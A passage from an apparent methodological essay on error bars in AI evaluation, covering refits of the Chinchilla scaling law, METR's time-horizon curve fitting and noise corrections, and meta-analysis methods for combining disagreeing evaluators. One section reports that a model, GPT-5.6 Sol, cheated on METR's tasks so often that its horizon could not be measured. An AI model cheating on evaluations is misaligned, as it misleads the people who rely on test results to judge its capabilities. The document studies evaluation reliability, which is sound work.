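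The corrected interval has weaknesses too. When Besiroglu and colleagues put the five excluded runs back, the estimate of *a* hardly changed, but its standard error rose from 0.018 to 0.032. Convergence is also hard to guarantee. Mlodozeniec and Frei tested the usual method with 3,125 starting points on four sets of scaling data, including the rebuilt Chinchilla runs, and it ended between 2% and 180% above the lowest possible fitting loss.

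### How METR computes a time horizon

METR's 228 tasks belong to about 80 families of similar tasks. METR fits a separate logistic curve to each model's results:

probability of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, and h is the 50% time horizon, because the probability of success is one half when t equals h. The slope β (unrelated to the exponent in the Chinchilla law) sets how fast the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). For Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon is 11 hours 59 minutes and the 80% horizon is about 1 hour 10 minutes, so β is about 0.6. Doubling the length of a task therefore multiplies the model's odds of success by about 0.66.

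METR groups similar tasks into families and weights each task by 1 divided by the square root of the number of tasks in its family. In a family of 16 tasks, each has a weight of 1/4, so the whole family counts as much as four tasks that are each alone in their family. This stops a large family from dominating the fit.

METR's bootstrap resamples families, tasks and attempts, then recomputes the weights and refits the curve each time. The interval therefore leaves out uncertainty about anything that stays the same in every refit, such as the logistic formula and the recorded human times.

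Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The upper end is so high because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, none of which is longer than 30 hours. With few failures on long tasks, the data hardly limit how far right the curve could go.

### METR's audit of its own model

In March 2026, METR published an audit of these choices, shortly after correcting a mistake in its fitting program. The program had included a regularization term, a penalty on large values of β, which made every curve slightly too flat. Flattening a curve leaves its average success over all the tasks roughly unchanged. Most of the tasks are shorter than a strong model's horizon, so its flatter curve reaches 50% at a greater length. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The bootstrap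 had not revealed the error because every refit included the same penalty.

The audit also raised doubts about the logistic curve itself. Models occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial, and these failures strongly influence the fit. A failure on a task to which the curve gives a 99.9% chance of success lowers the log-likelihood ten times as much as a failure on a task with a 50% chance. Such failures therefore flatten the fitted curve. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 to 9 hours despite the better results, while its 80% horizon almost doubled.

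A rough look at the residuals supports this. According to *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a critical post from April 2026, Opus 4.6 succeeded 94% of the time on tasks of 16 minutes to 1.1 hours. The fitted curve predicts success rates of about 80% to 91% over that range.

METR tried 11 alternative methods. Some changed the shape of the curve, some made the fit less sensitive to single failures, and some used local averages instead of a formula. For Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of 2. Most alternatives gave a lower 50% horizon, by up to 35%. Other models were generally less affected because their horizons are further from the edge of the task suite.

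METR tested which curve predicts best by leaving out one task family at a time. It fitted each curve to a model's other results, predicted that model's success on the missing family, and measured the error. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model predicted best. Estimating a separate slope for each model apparently adds more noise than information.

Based on METR's figures, the estimate for Opus 4.6 under this common-slope curve is about 8 hours 20 minutes, 30% below the published one. Several other curves, including METR's standard one, predicted almost as well, so the test doesn't establish which curve is best. Still, it suggests that the published 12 hours is at the high end of what the data support.

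Another check used only the 194 private tasks. The other 34 are public, so a developer could have trained a model on them. Most models' 50% horizons changed by 5% to 10%, in either direction, but Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from RE-Bench, a set of five machine-learning research tasks. On one of them, Opus 4.5 had never succeeded and Opus 4.6 always did.

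Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that the drop only reflects how much a few tasks can affect the estimate. If so, the published interval already accounts for that sensitivity, because the bootstrap resamples the tasks. If the tasks were in the model's training data, the estimate would be biased, and the interval wouldn't show that bias.

### Noise in the task lengths

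METR treats the human time for each task as exact, but many of these times are rough. Some come from timing one or more people, called baseliners, as they completed the task. When no baseliner completed a task, a researcher estimated the time. METR compared different attempts at the same task and found that 80% of single attempts fall within about a factor of 3 of the true length. For the researchers' estimates, the factor is 4.

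This noise can also bias horizon estimates upward. The longest recorded task times are probably too high on average, because a task is more likely to rank among the longest if its time was overestimated. A model that solves these tasks then appears to have a longer horizon than it does. When METR capped all task lengths at 8 hours, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by 10% to 15%.

METR also used SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". The method adds more noise to the data, measures the effect, and extends the pattern backwards to estimate the result with no noise:

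1. The analyst estimates the noise already in the data. METR used a standard deviation of 0.78 in the logarithm of a single baseline, and 1.05 for a researcher's estimate.
2. The analyst adds random noise with λ times the existing variance. METR made 200 noisy datasets for each value of λ.
3. After refitting the curve to every dataset, the analyst fits the average pattern, which METR took to be horizon(λ) = observed horizon × e^(kλ).
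4. Setting λ to −1 removes the original noise, so the corrected horizon is the observed horizon × e^(−k).

For Opus 4.6 and the standard curve, the correction is 36%, so doubling the noise variance would raise the horizon by a factor of 1/0.64, or about 1.6, on average. The next table gives the model's 50% horizon in hours under four curves. The uncorrected values for all but the standard curve follow from METR's percentages.

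| Curve | All tasks | All tasks, after SIMEX | Private tasks | Private tasks, after SIMEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard logistic | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.2 | 5.3 |
| Logistic with at most 99.5% success | 11.2 | 7.1 | 7.0 | 5.2 |
| Logistic with a common slope | 8.4 | 7.9 | 5.8 | 5.6 |
| Weibull (from survival analysis) | 11.2 | 6.8 | 7.5 | 5.2 |

The curves disagree much less after the correction. Some of the earlier disagreement may therefore have come from different reactions to the same noise.

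METR puts the likely reduction for Opus 4.6 at 25% to 40% under the standard curve, but warns against relying on these figures. No data exist with less noise than the real data, so the last step is extrapolation. Doubling the noise variance in the simulations also had inconsistent effects, sometimes leaving the horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubling it. METR can't rule out a reduction anywhere from 0% to 60%.

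METR concludes that reasonable choices generally leave the estimate within the published interval. This is true, but it is a weak test because the interval runs from 5 to 66 hours. Shifting the whole interval down by 36% would give 3.2 to 42 hours. Adding the uncertainty about this correction would widen the interval by only about 6%, treating 0% to 60% as a 95% range for the correction. The main problem is therefore the interval's centre rather than its width.

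The correction made little difference to the 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5, so the noise would also exaggerate recent progress. If horizons double every four months, an overstatement by a factor of 1.6 equals about two and a half months of progress.

### Does the logistic curve create the trend?

The post *How to game the METR plot* objects that most of the progress in 2025 was in the 1-to-4-hour range, where METR's suite then had only 14 tasks. Many were cybersecurity contests or machine-learning exercises, which developers already train for. The post's example of the effect on the fit is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved about 60% of tasks lasting 1 to 2 hours but got a 50% horizon of 59 minutes because it solved none of the six lasting 2 to 4 hours. The 95% Wilson interval for 0 out of 6 extends to 39%, so the failures that pulled the curve down were weak evidence.

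The post also suggests that the logistic formula produces the exponential trend almost automatically, since overall accuracy and a fixed slope are enough to reproduce it. A METR researcher replied that a different curve also gives an exponential trend, and attributed the trend to task lengths that are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale and scores that rise at a fairly steady rate. Another commenter used local regression, which assumes no overall formula, and found a similar trend with somewhat wider intervals.

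These replies address the objection to the logistic curve but not the one about the tasks. The wider intervals show that part of METR's precision comes from assuming that curve. Under this assumption, results on 10-minute tasks help estimate a 50% point at several hours, which is useful only if the curve holds over that range.

A Bayesian reanalysis, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, examines the trend across models instead. It uses item response theory and allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty. Four trend shapes fit the data about equally well but give very different forecasts. One of them levels off and almost never reaches the thresholds in the table.

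| Trend in the logarithm of the horizon | Horizon reaches one month (95% credible interval) | Horizon reaches 125 years (95% credible interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |

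Each interval is calculated as if its own curve were right. For the 125-year threshold, the straight line gives a range of a little over two years, while the three curves together span more than five years. The post also says that all of its intervals are too narrow because it treats the human times as exact.

The shapes fit "about equally well" only in a loose sense, because their estimated log predictive densities for left-out data differ by up to about 6 points. If all the results were independent, 6 points would correspond to a likelihood ratio of about 400. But repeated attempts at the same task are not independent, which exaggerates such differences, and the gap falls to about 3 points when older models are included. The data therefore provide some information about the shape but don't settle it.

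The post's other main claim was that METR overstated 80% horizons roughly tenfold. The reasoning was that METR's curve described a task of average difficulty for its length, and so left out how hard tasks lower the average success rate. People who work with METR replied that METR fits its curve to all the tasks at each length, so the variation in difficulty already flattens the curve. The post's author then withdrew that description of METR's method. A METR statistician who also modelled difficulty explicitly got 80% horizons about twice METR's for the leading models.

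### Too wide or too narrow

*You’re gonna need a bigger boat* calls METR's intervals "egregious" because those of GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap even though Claude 3.5 Sonnet is obviously better. A METR researcher replied that most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, which all models share, so differences between models are generally significant.

That reply is right for models with very different time horizons, but not for models with similar ones. Given the intervals METR published in January 2026, the difference between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 would be significant only if the two models shared at least 84% of their error variance. In METR's small set of repeated evaluations, about a sixth of the variance came from rerunning the same tasks, so the shared part is probably no more than about 83%, which makes the difference borderline significant at best.

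The intervals are also about as wide as the number of tasks implies. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* noted that Opus 4.5 had roughly twice GPT-5's horizon, with an overall accuracy of 75% against 70%. On the 170 tasks METR used then, an accuracy of 75% has a standard error of about 3.3 points. If 5 points correspond to a factor of 2 in horizon, a 95% interval should extend by a factor of about 2.5 in each direction. METR says its error bars have historically been a factor of about 2 in each direction, and wider for recent models. The Chinchilla interval failed this kind of check by a factor of almost 50.

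Other critics object to what the intervals leave out. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR timed a small and biased sample of people on unrealistic tasks. METR concedes that top engineers would be faster than its baseliners, and that different conventions for human times could change the horizons by more than a factor of 1.25. For example, METR ignores baseliners' failed attempts because they often failed for irrelevant reasons. Counting these attempts as evidence that a task takes longer would raise the measured task lengths and the horizons, so ignoring them creates a bias in the opposite direction to the one SIMEX corrects.

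Both kinds of critic can be right, because they have different claims in mind. The intervals are too wide for comparing two models on the same tasks, but too narrow for a claim about how much human work a model can do, because they omit the uncertainty in the human times. The complaint about realism is about validity, so more baselines wouldn't answer it. Naam makes a similar complaint in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), arguing that extrapolations from METR's horizons greatly overestimate what AI can do on real research tasks.

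### GPT-5.6 Sol and the update of November 2026

On 26 June 2026, METR (2026) reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the highest detected rate of cheating of any public model METR had tested with its usual harness. The horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored those attempts. R&D World gives the three results:

| Treatment of attempts classified as cheating | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
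| Failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400 hours) |
| Successes | Over 270 hours |

The usual rule assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly, and the most generous rule assumes that it could. The two estimates differ by a factor of at least 24, and the true answer probably lies between them. Leaving out the cheating attempts cost METR data from some of its most informative tasks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The resulting interval is very wide but still excludes 11.3 hours. METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

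METR published a capability update on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) includes robustness checks and appendices on estimating task difficulty and on diagnostics for time horizons. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report, the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks.

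Longer tasks should help METR place an upper limit on strong models' time horizons. But it is harder to find people to complete longer tasks, so METR may have to rely more on estimated times, which are noisier than measured ones. In one open-ended task, models designed new evaluations, and METR's researchers scored them and found none useful. Scores like these also vary with the choice of raters, a source of error that automatic scoring avoids.

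### What exposed each problem

| Problem | What exposed it | What the auditor needed |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla: wrong parameters | Residuals, then a better fit of the same formula | The loss of each run |
| Chinchilla: interval too narrow | A sample-size bound, then independent refits of each resample | For the bound, the interval, the number of runs and a rough standard error |
| METR: penalty on steep curves | Refitting without the penalty | Task results and the fitting code |
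| METR: curve too flat | Other curves, and predictions for left-out families | Task results |
| METR: noisy task lengths | Repeated human baselines, then SIMEX | Separate times from several people |
| METR: cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol | A change in the scoring rule | Records of what the model did in each attempt |

Residuals were decisive only for the Chinchilla parameters. They could not have shown that the Chinchilla interval was too narrow, because they depend on the fitted curve and not on the interval reported for it. After Besiroglu and colleagues undid the rounding, the residual plot looked reasonable, but the interval was still almost 50 times too narrow.

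Another reason noise in METR's task lengths is hard to see in the residuals is that it flattens the apparent relationship between length and success, and the fitted slope becomes flatter too. The curve can then fit the success data well using the recorded lengths and still give the wrong horizon for the true lengths.

In both fits, every bootstrap resample repeated the analyst's mistake. For Chinchilla, the fitting program stopped too early, which made all the refits nearly identical and the interval too narrow. METR's penalty pushed all the refits of strong models in the same direction, which moved the interval without making it suspiciously narrow. A sample-size bound can catch an error like Chinchilla's, but catching one like METR's requires refitting under different assumptions.

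## Correcting error bars that are too narrow

When an error bar is too narrow because someone used the wrong formula, the auditor can recompute it from the item results. More often, the evaluators never varied something that affects the score, such as the judge or the harness. The best remedy then is to vary it and measure how much the score changes. If that is impossible but several independent results exist, the auditor can estimate the missing variance from how much they differ and add it to each result's variance. Multiplying every error bar by the same factor is usually the last choice, because it assumes that all the error bars are too narrow by the same proportion, which is seldom true of AI evaluations.

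Suppose five evaluators test the same model, each on its own sample of about 525 items from the same population. They report scores of 70, 74, 66, 73 and 67%, each with a standard error of 2 points. The mean is 70%, with a standard error of 2/√5 = 0.89 points. The squared distances from the mean add up to 50, so chi-squared is 50/2² = 12.5 on 4 degrees of freedom. If the error bars were right, a value at least this high would occur 1.4% of the time.

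### Measuring the missing source

Suppose each of five evaluators used its own harness and its own judge. One team could run the model on 100 items under all five harnesses and have all five judges grade every answer. This crossed pilot, which combines every harness with every judge, takes 500 runs and 2,500 grades. A mixed model then separates the harness effect from the judge effect.

Suppose the standard deviation in the pilot is 2.5 points between harnesses and 1.5 between judges, with negligible interactions. These differences add a variance of 2.5² + 1.5² = 8.5 to each evaluator's existing variance of 2² = 4. The standard error of a single evaluator's score rises from 2 to √12.5 = 3.5 points, and the standard error of the mean across the five evaluators rises from 0.89 to √(12.5/5) = 1.58.

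Unlike the other remedies, a pilot identifies the cause of the error, so the evaluators can often remove some of it instead of only reporting it. If the claim concerns one particular harness, all five can rerun their tests with it. Only the judges and items then differ, and the standard error of the mean falls to √((4 + 2.25)/5) = 1.12. Messing suggests that a judge whose average is far from the others may need recalibrating or removing, and that items on which judges strongly disagree need a closer look.

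A pilot treats the versions it compares as interchangeable measures of the same thing. Messing requires prompt versions to have the same task or rubric, inserted content, answer format, reasoning level and scoring method. He also assumes that the random effects are independent and that interactions between three or more factors are small enough to treat as leftover error. In his simulations, four violations of the assumptions and a test with ambiguous items produced biases of at most 9%.

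The small number of harnesses and judges in the pilot is a more serious limit. With five harnesses, an estimated standard deviation of 2.5 points has a 95% interval from about 1.5 to 7.2 points. A pilot that small can show that harnesses matter, but gives only a rough idea of how much.

Evaluators pick some settings deliberately, such as the temperature or scoring method, rather than sampling them from a population, so they have no wider set of choices to generalise to. Messing recommends averaging over such choices or reporting how the score changes with them.

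### Adding an excess variance

Without a pilot, the auditor can estimate the missing variance from the disagreement between evaluators. Medical researchers do this in random-effects meta-analysis, which combines clinical trials whose results differ by more than their error bars allow. It treats each trial as having its own true effect:

reported result = overall mean + the trial's own deviation + measurement error

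The deviations have a variance of τ², the excess variance. Measurement error has the variance that the trial reported. *A re-evaluation of the 'quantile approximation method' for random effects meta-analysis* describes the method of DerSimonian and Laird as the most common way to fit this model. They chose the τ² at which chi-squared, which meta-analysts call Q, would equal its expected value:

τ² = (Q − (k − 1)) / (Σw − Σw²/Σw), or 0 if this is negative

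Here k is the number of results and each weight w is 1/SE². In the example, each w is 0.25, so τ² = (12.5 − 4)/(1.25 − 0.25) = 8.5, and the excess standard deviation τ is 2.9 points. The auditor adds 8.5 to every evaluator's variance and recalculates the weights and the mean. The mean remains 70, and its standard error becomes 1.58, the same as with the pilot.

The method assumes that the excess is the same size for every evaluator, however many items each used. This is reasonable when the evaluators' error bars leave out variation between judges or harnesses, since a judge's leniency doesn't shrink as the benchmark grows. The method also assumes that the deviations are independent and average zero.

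Five results give a poor estimate of τ², with a 95% interval for the excess standard deviation of 0.7 to 10 points. The usual interval of 1.96 standard errors ignores this uncertainty. IntHout, Ioannidis and Borm (2014), in *The Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman method for random effects meta-analysis is straightforward*, warn that the DerSimonian–Laird approach often gives the wrong rate of false alarms. They recommend the method in their title, which estimates the standard error from the weighted spread of the results and uses a t distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. For five results, this replaces 1.96 with 2.78 and widens the interval from 66.9 to 73.1 to 65.6 to 74.4. Bowyer and colleagues accept the normal approximation for benchmarks with thousands of items, but here the approximation depends on the number of evaluators, which is only five, rather than on their 2,600 items.

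The same correction works for scores around a trend line. The auditor adds a common variance to every point until reduced chi-squared falls to 1. But the added variance then also includes any error in the shape of the line, because the auditor can't use reduced chi-squared to separate that error from extra scatter in the scores.

### Multiplying by the Birge ratio

Physicists more often multiply every error bar by the Birge ratio, the square root of reduced chi-squared. In the example, the ratio is √(12.5/4) = 1.77. Multiplying by it raises each evaluator's standard error from 2 to 3.5 points and the mean's from 0.89 to 1.58. Both methods give the same answer when the reported standard errors are all equal.

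The best-known user of this method is the Particle Data Group, which compiles measurements of the properties of particles. The group's *Review of Particle Physics* (2024) explains the reasoning. A large chi-squared probably means that at least one experiment has underestimated its error. Since the group doesn't know which, it assumes that all of them did so by the same factor. Its rule depends on reduced chi-squared:

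- At 1 or below, it accepts the average and its error, unless it knows of problems with the data.
- Somewhat above 1, it multiplies the error of the average by the Birge ratio, which it calls the scale factor S.
- If the value is very large, it may refuse to give an average, or may replace the calculated error with an educated guess.

When the errors vary widely, the group calculates S only from experiments whose error is below 3√N times the unscaled error of the mean, where N is the number of experiments. For the five evaluators, this limit would be 6 points. Imprecise experiments hardly affect the mean, but their residuals are small relative to their errors, so including them would lower S and hide a conflict between the precise experiments. The group prints S beside the result so that readers can see that the experiments disagree and can undo the scaling.

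D'Agostini (2020), in *On a curious bias arising when the √(χ²/ν) scaling prescription is first applied*, points out that this scaling factor takes no account of how surprising the disagreement is. A reduced chi-squared of 2 has a p-value of 0.09 with 4 degrees of freedom and 0.005 with 20, but the error bars grow by a factor of √2 in both cases. He also objects that scaling leaves the mean unchanged, even when the results are skewed or fall into two clusters.

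Erler and Ferro-Hernández (2020) raise another objection in *Alternative to the application of PDG scale factors*, that the correction depends on how people divide up the data. If each of the five evaluators reported two half-samples separately, chi-squared would be about 17.5 on 9 degrees of freedom, and the Birge ratio would fall from 1.77 to 1.39 with no new data. The excess-variance method has the same flaw if the auditor treats the halves as ten separate evaluators, so results from one evaluator should stay together. Erler and Ferro-Hernández also note that a single result gets no correction, even though there is no other result to check it against.

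Applying the factor twice can change the mean. D'Agostini found this in measurements of the mass of a particle called the charged kaon. One of the six published results was itself an average of four measurements, with an error already multiplied by 1.52. Combining the six results gives 493.677 ± 0.012 MeV, while combining all nine original measurements gives 493.664 ± 0.011 MeV. The shift is about as large as the error bar. Averaging leaderboard scores that already have corrected error bars could shift the mean in the same way, so the auditor should start from the original results.

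The choice of factor is also open to dispute. For the gravitational constant, the committee that recommends values of physical constants has used the factor that brings every standardized residual below 2. *Shades of Dark Uncertainty and Consensus Value for the Newtonian Constant of Gravitation* (Merkatas, Toman and colleagues, 2019) shows that this is too strict, because even with correct error bars, a set of 16 results has a 53% chance of including at least one residual above 2.

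### When the standard errors differ

If the evaluator who reported 74 gave a standard error of 1 point instead of 2, and nothing else changed, chi-squared would be 20, the Birge ratio would be 2.24 and the excess variance would be 11.6.

| Method | Weight of the evaluator with SE 1 | Mean | SE of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 50% | 71.5 | 0.71 |
| Birge ratio | 50% | 71.5 | 1.58 |
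| Excess variance | 24% | 70.2 | 1.73 |

The Birge method multiplies all the error bars by the same factor, which preserves their ratios, so one evaluator still gets as much weight as the other four together. Adding the same variance to all of them makes the weights more equal. If that evaluator's standard error is small because it includes only the variation between reruns, the Birge method would give the evaluator extra weight for omitting other sources of error.

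The two approaches can give very different results. Merkatas and colleagues applied both to 16 measurements of the gravitational constant, whose chi-squared was 198 on 15 degrees of freedom. A scaling model gave 6.67429 ± 0.00013 and the DerSimonian–Laird method gave 6.67399 ± 0.00025, in units of 10⁻¹¹ m³ kg⁻¹ s⁻². The DerSimonian–Laird error bar is almost twice as wide. Under scaling, four of the less precise experiments contributed almost nothing to the result.

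Whether to scale the standard errors or add a variance term depends on how the missing error changes with the size of the evaluation. If all the evaluators ignored groups of five related items with a correlation of 0.5, every standard error is too small by a factor of √3, whether the benchmark has 200 items or 20,000, so scaling is correct. If they left out variance from the judge or the harness, that variance is the same at any size, so adding it is correct. The second case is more likely when large evaluations disagree, because having more items already reduces the other errors.

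If the auditor can't tell whether the errors should be scaled or an excess variance added, adding the variance is safer. Bodnar and Eriksson (2021), in *Bayesian model selection*, describe earlier simulations that generated data under each assumption and analysed them under the other. Intervals from the excess-variance model still contained the true mean about 95% of the time when the errors had really been scaled, but the scaling model's intervals were unreliable when the data had an excess variance. The excess-variance model is not always the better description, though. When Bodnar and Eriksson compared the two models on measurements of the gravitational constant, scaling explained the data better.

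Merkatas and colleagues object that both methods penalise results near the consensus as much as those far from it. They propose letting the amount of excess variance differ between groups of results. That could help when one evaluator has made a mistake, but it is risky when most evaluators have made the same mistake. The Particle Data Group warns that the error is sometimes in the main body of the data. Four evaluators may agree because they use the same default harness, while the outlier may be the only one who used a suitable time limit.

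### Predicting a new evaluator's score

The interval from 65.6 to 74.4 is for the average over all evaluators like these five. A sixth evaluator's score will vary more, because it includes that evaluator's own harness, judge, items and runs. With a reported standard error of 2 points, its variance around the estimated mean is:

8.5 (excess) + 4 (measurement) + 2.5 (uncertainty in the mean) = 15

The standard error of the prediction is therefore 3.9 points, and the 95% interval runs from 59.2 to 80.8. A sixth score of 62 would fall well outside the interval for the mean but would still be consistent with the first five. Testing more evaluators would shrink the width of the interval for the mean towards zero, but the standard error for a new score would never fall below about 3.5 points (√12.5).

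The two corrections give the same answer for the mean when the standard errors are equal, but they can give different answers for the next result. Suppose a sixth evaluator uses 16 times as many items, which reduces its reported standard error to 0.5 points.

| What the auditor wants to know | SE with the Birge ratio | SE with excess variance |
|---|---|---|
| The mean over evaluators | 1.6 points | 1.6 points |
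| A new score with a reported SE of 2 | 3.9 points | 3.9 points |
| A new score with a reported SE of 0.5 | 1.8 points | 3.4 points |

With the Birge ratio, a large enough evaluation can make almost all of the new evaluator's error disappear. With excess variance, it can't.

### What no rescaling repairs

All of these corrections use the spread between results, so they miss any error that moves every result in the same direction. If all five evaluators used the same lenient judge, for example, the corrected interval would still be centered on the wrong value.

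Shared items cause a similar problem. Suppose the five evaluators had used the same 525 items, and the choice of items accounted for 76% of the variance in each reported standard error, as in the made-up benchmark of mostly all-or-nothing items. This variance, about 3.0, is common to all five evaluators, so averaging doesn't reduce it. The standard error for the wider population of items would be √(2.5 + 3.0) ≈ 2.4 points, but the estimate from the spread between evaluators would still be 1.58.

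Rescaling the error bars also can't correct for a curve of the wrong shape. Suppose an index starts at 0, rises by 6 points a year for two years and then by 14 a year for two more, and is measured every six months without any error. A straight line fitted to the nine points has a slope of 10 and typically misses them by about 3 points. The auditor might interpret this as an excess standard deviation of 3 and widen the error bars. For two years after the last measurement, the line predicts 56, with a 95% interval from 46 to 67. If the recent pace continues, the true value will be 68, which is outside even the widened interval.

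For problems like these, the auditor should give a range over defensible analyses. The Particle Data Group often does this for partial-wave analyses, in which different techniques applied to the same collision data give different results. It quotes a range, which it thinks probably contains the true value, instead of an average with an error bar.

Suppose the five evaluators in the example shared one judge. Accepting its grades gives a score of 70%, correcting them with a set of human labels gives 67%, and regrading the answers with another judge gives 72%. The auditor would report "67% to 72%, depending on the grading method", along with the interval for each method. A single wider bar around 70% would not show that correcting with human labels lowers the score. In a real case, METR reported separate horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, one for each way of scoring its cheating.

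A range of estimates from several analyses has no confidence level. Adding analyses can only widen the range, so leaving out inconvenient ones narrows it. The auditor should therefore choose the analyses before seeing their results, explain why each is defensible for the claim, and drop only those that fail a separate check, such as predicting results left out of the fit. The range can still exclude the true value if every analysis contains the same mistake.

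### Checking a correction by simulation

The auditor can test a correction on artificial data, where the true answer is known:

1. Choose a true score and realistic sizes for each source of variation.
2. Generate results with the structure of the real evaluation, including the same number of evaluators, groups of items and runs per item.
3. Apply the entire correction, including any rule about when to use it, and compute the 95% interval.
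4. Repeat this thousands of times and count how often the interval contains the true score.

With 1,000 repetitions, a coverage of 95% is accurate to about ±1.4 points, and with 10,000 to about ±0.4.

The next table shows the coverage that a long simulation of the five-evaluator example would produce, assuming normal errors. Because the standard errors are equal, "corrected" can mean corrected with either the Birge ratio or the excess variance. In the last column, a shared error with a standard deviation of 3 points shifts all five evaluators' scores together.

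| How the auditor makes the 95% interval | No excess variance | Excess SD of 2.9 points | The same excess plus a shared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 95% | 73% | 39% |
| Corrected only if chi-squared is significant at the 5% level | 95% | 86% | 57% |
| Corrected whenever reduced chi-squared is above 1 | 96% | 90% | 60% |
| SE always taken from the spread, with the multiplier of 2.78 | 95% | 95% | 73% |

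Correcting the error bars only when chi-squared is significant works poorly, because with five evaluators the test misses excess scatter of this size 45% of the time. Correcting whenever reduced chi-squared is above 1 works better, but the intervals are still too narrow because they treat the estimated excess as exact. Only the method with the larger multiplier reaches 95% coverage, and it does so with or without excess scatter.

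The last column shows how a simulation can mislead. An auditor who forgot the shared error would simulate the middle case, find 95% coverage and approve the method, although its real coverage was 73%. The auditor should repeat the simulation under rival assumptions, for example with errors that are multiplied instead of added, or with one evaluator far from the rest. A method that works under all of them is more trustworthy than one that works only under its own assumptions. But the auditor has to get the size of the shared error from outside the data, such as from tests on new items or a comparison with human labels.

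Coverage can also be too high. If a test has 80% power to detect a difference between two models, doubling a standard error that was already correct reduces the power to 13%. The method with the larger multiplier loses less power. When there is no excess variance, its intervals are on average a third wider than the uncorrected ones, which is a reasonable precaution with only five evaluators.

D'Agostini complains that people worry only about error bars that look too small, and never scale one down when chi-squared is low. He quotes an international guide to measurement, which says that uncertainties should be "realistic rather than safe". I agree with the principle, but in AI evaluation a low chi-squared is a weak reason to narrow an error bar, because shared items also lower it. An auditor who suspects that an error bar is too wide should measure its components or simulate its coverage before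 shrinking it.

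## Reporting uncertainty so that others can check it

Most of the checks and corrections described so far need information that evaluators often leave out, such as which items share a source. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 100,000 published results for 5,816 models and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the temperature or the prompt template. Some of those settings may be in documents that the study's software didn't read, but an outsider would have to hunt for them too. For 98.2% of the pairings of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score, so readers usually can't compare it with anyone else's.

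### What an outsider needs

In this section's invented example, Model B answers 500 items, five from each of 100 documents, with five runs per item, and scores 74%. The score's standard error is 0.4 points as an estimate of benchmark accuracy and 2.6 points as an estimate of generalized accuracy. A reader who sees only "74%, ±" and a number can't tell which standard error it is, so the report has to name the estimand. It also has to give separate counts of items, groups and runs, because "2,500 results" could mean 500 items with five runs each or 2,500 items with one.

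The interval needs a level and a method, and a bootstrap needs a statement of what the analyst resampled. "Bootstrapped 95% interval" could describe any of these:

| What the analyst resampled | 95% interval for model B (invented) |
|---|---|
| Runs within each item | ±0.8 points |
| Whole items | ±3.5 points |
| Whole documents | ±5.1 points |

Exclusions can matter as much as the method. Suppose the model ran out of time on 25 of the 500 items. If these count as failures, the score is 370/500, or 74%, but if the evaluators drop them, it is 370/475, or 78%. The report should state the rule for exclusions, how many items were excluded for each model, and whether the evaluators chose the rule before they saw the scores.

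With item-level results, an outsider can recompute the error bar instead of trusting the description of it. The file can be very simple:

| Item | Document | Model | Runs passed | Runs attempted | Note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7f3a | D12 | A | 5 | 5 | |
| 7f3a | D12 | B | 5 | 5 | |
| c901 | D12 | A | 0 | 5 | |
| c901 | D12 | B | 3 | 5 | |
| 44be | D57 | B | 0 | 5 | Timed out, counted as failure |

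An auditor can use these columns to compute the clustered standard error, separate the variance between runs from the variance between items, and pair the two models' results. Evaluators can use the existing format of Every Eval Ever, a community repository that Reuel and colleagues draw on. It stores both overall and item-level results and has converters for several common evaluation programs.

### Why trends need joint draws

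A file of scores with one error bar each is not enough to check a trend. The slope of a line is a weighted sum of the scores, and the variance of any weighted sum depends on how the errors move together:

Var(Σ wᵢsᵢ) = Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢwⱼ Cov(sᵢ, sⱼ)

For an ordinary least-squares slope, the weight wᵢ is (tᵢ − t̄)/Σ(t − t̄)², where t is the release date. The separate error bars give only the terms in which i and j are the same model. The other terms require covariances, each equal to the correlation between two models' errors times the product of their standard errors.

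Suppose five models came out a year apart and each score has a standard error of 3 points. These are three invented patterns of correlation that would produce exactly the same chart:

| How the errors are related | SE of the slope | SE of the line two years after the newest model |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.95 points a year | 4.0 points |
| Correlation of 0.7 between every pair of models | 0.52 points a year | 3.3 points |
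| Correlation of 0.7 between the two oldest models and between the two newest, and none otherwise | 1.18 points a year | 5.0 points |

The second pattern could arise if every model's score depended on the same items. The third could arise if the older models' scores depended mainly on the easy items and the newer models' on the hard ones. Separate error bars would therefore overstate the uncertainty of the slope in one case and understate it in the other, and a reader couldn't tell which case applied.

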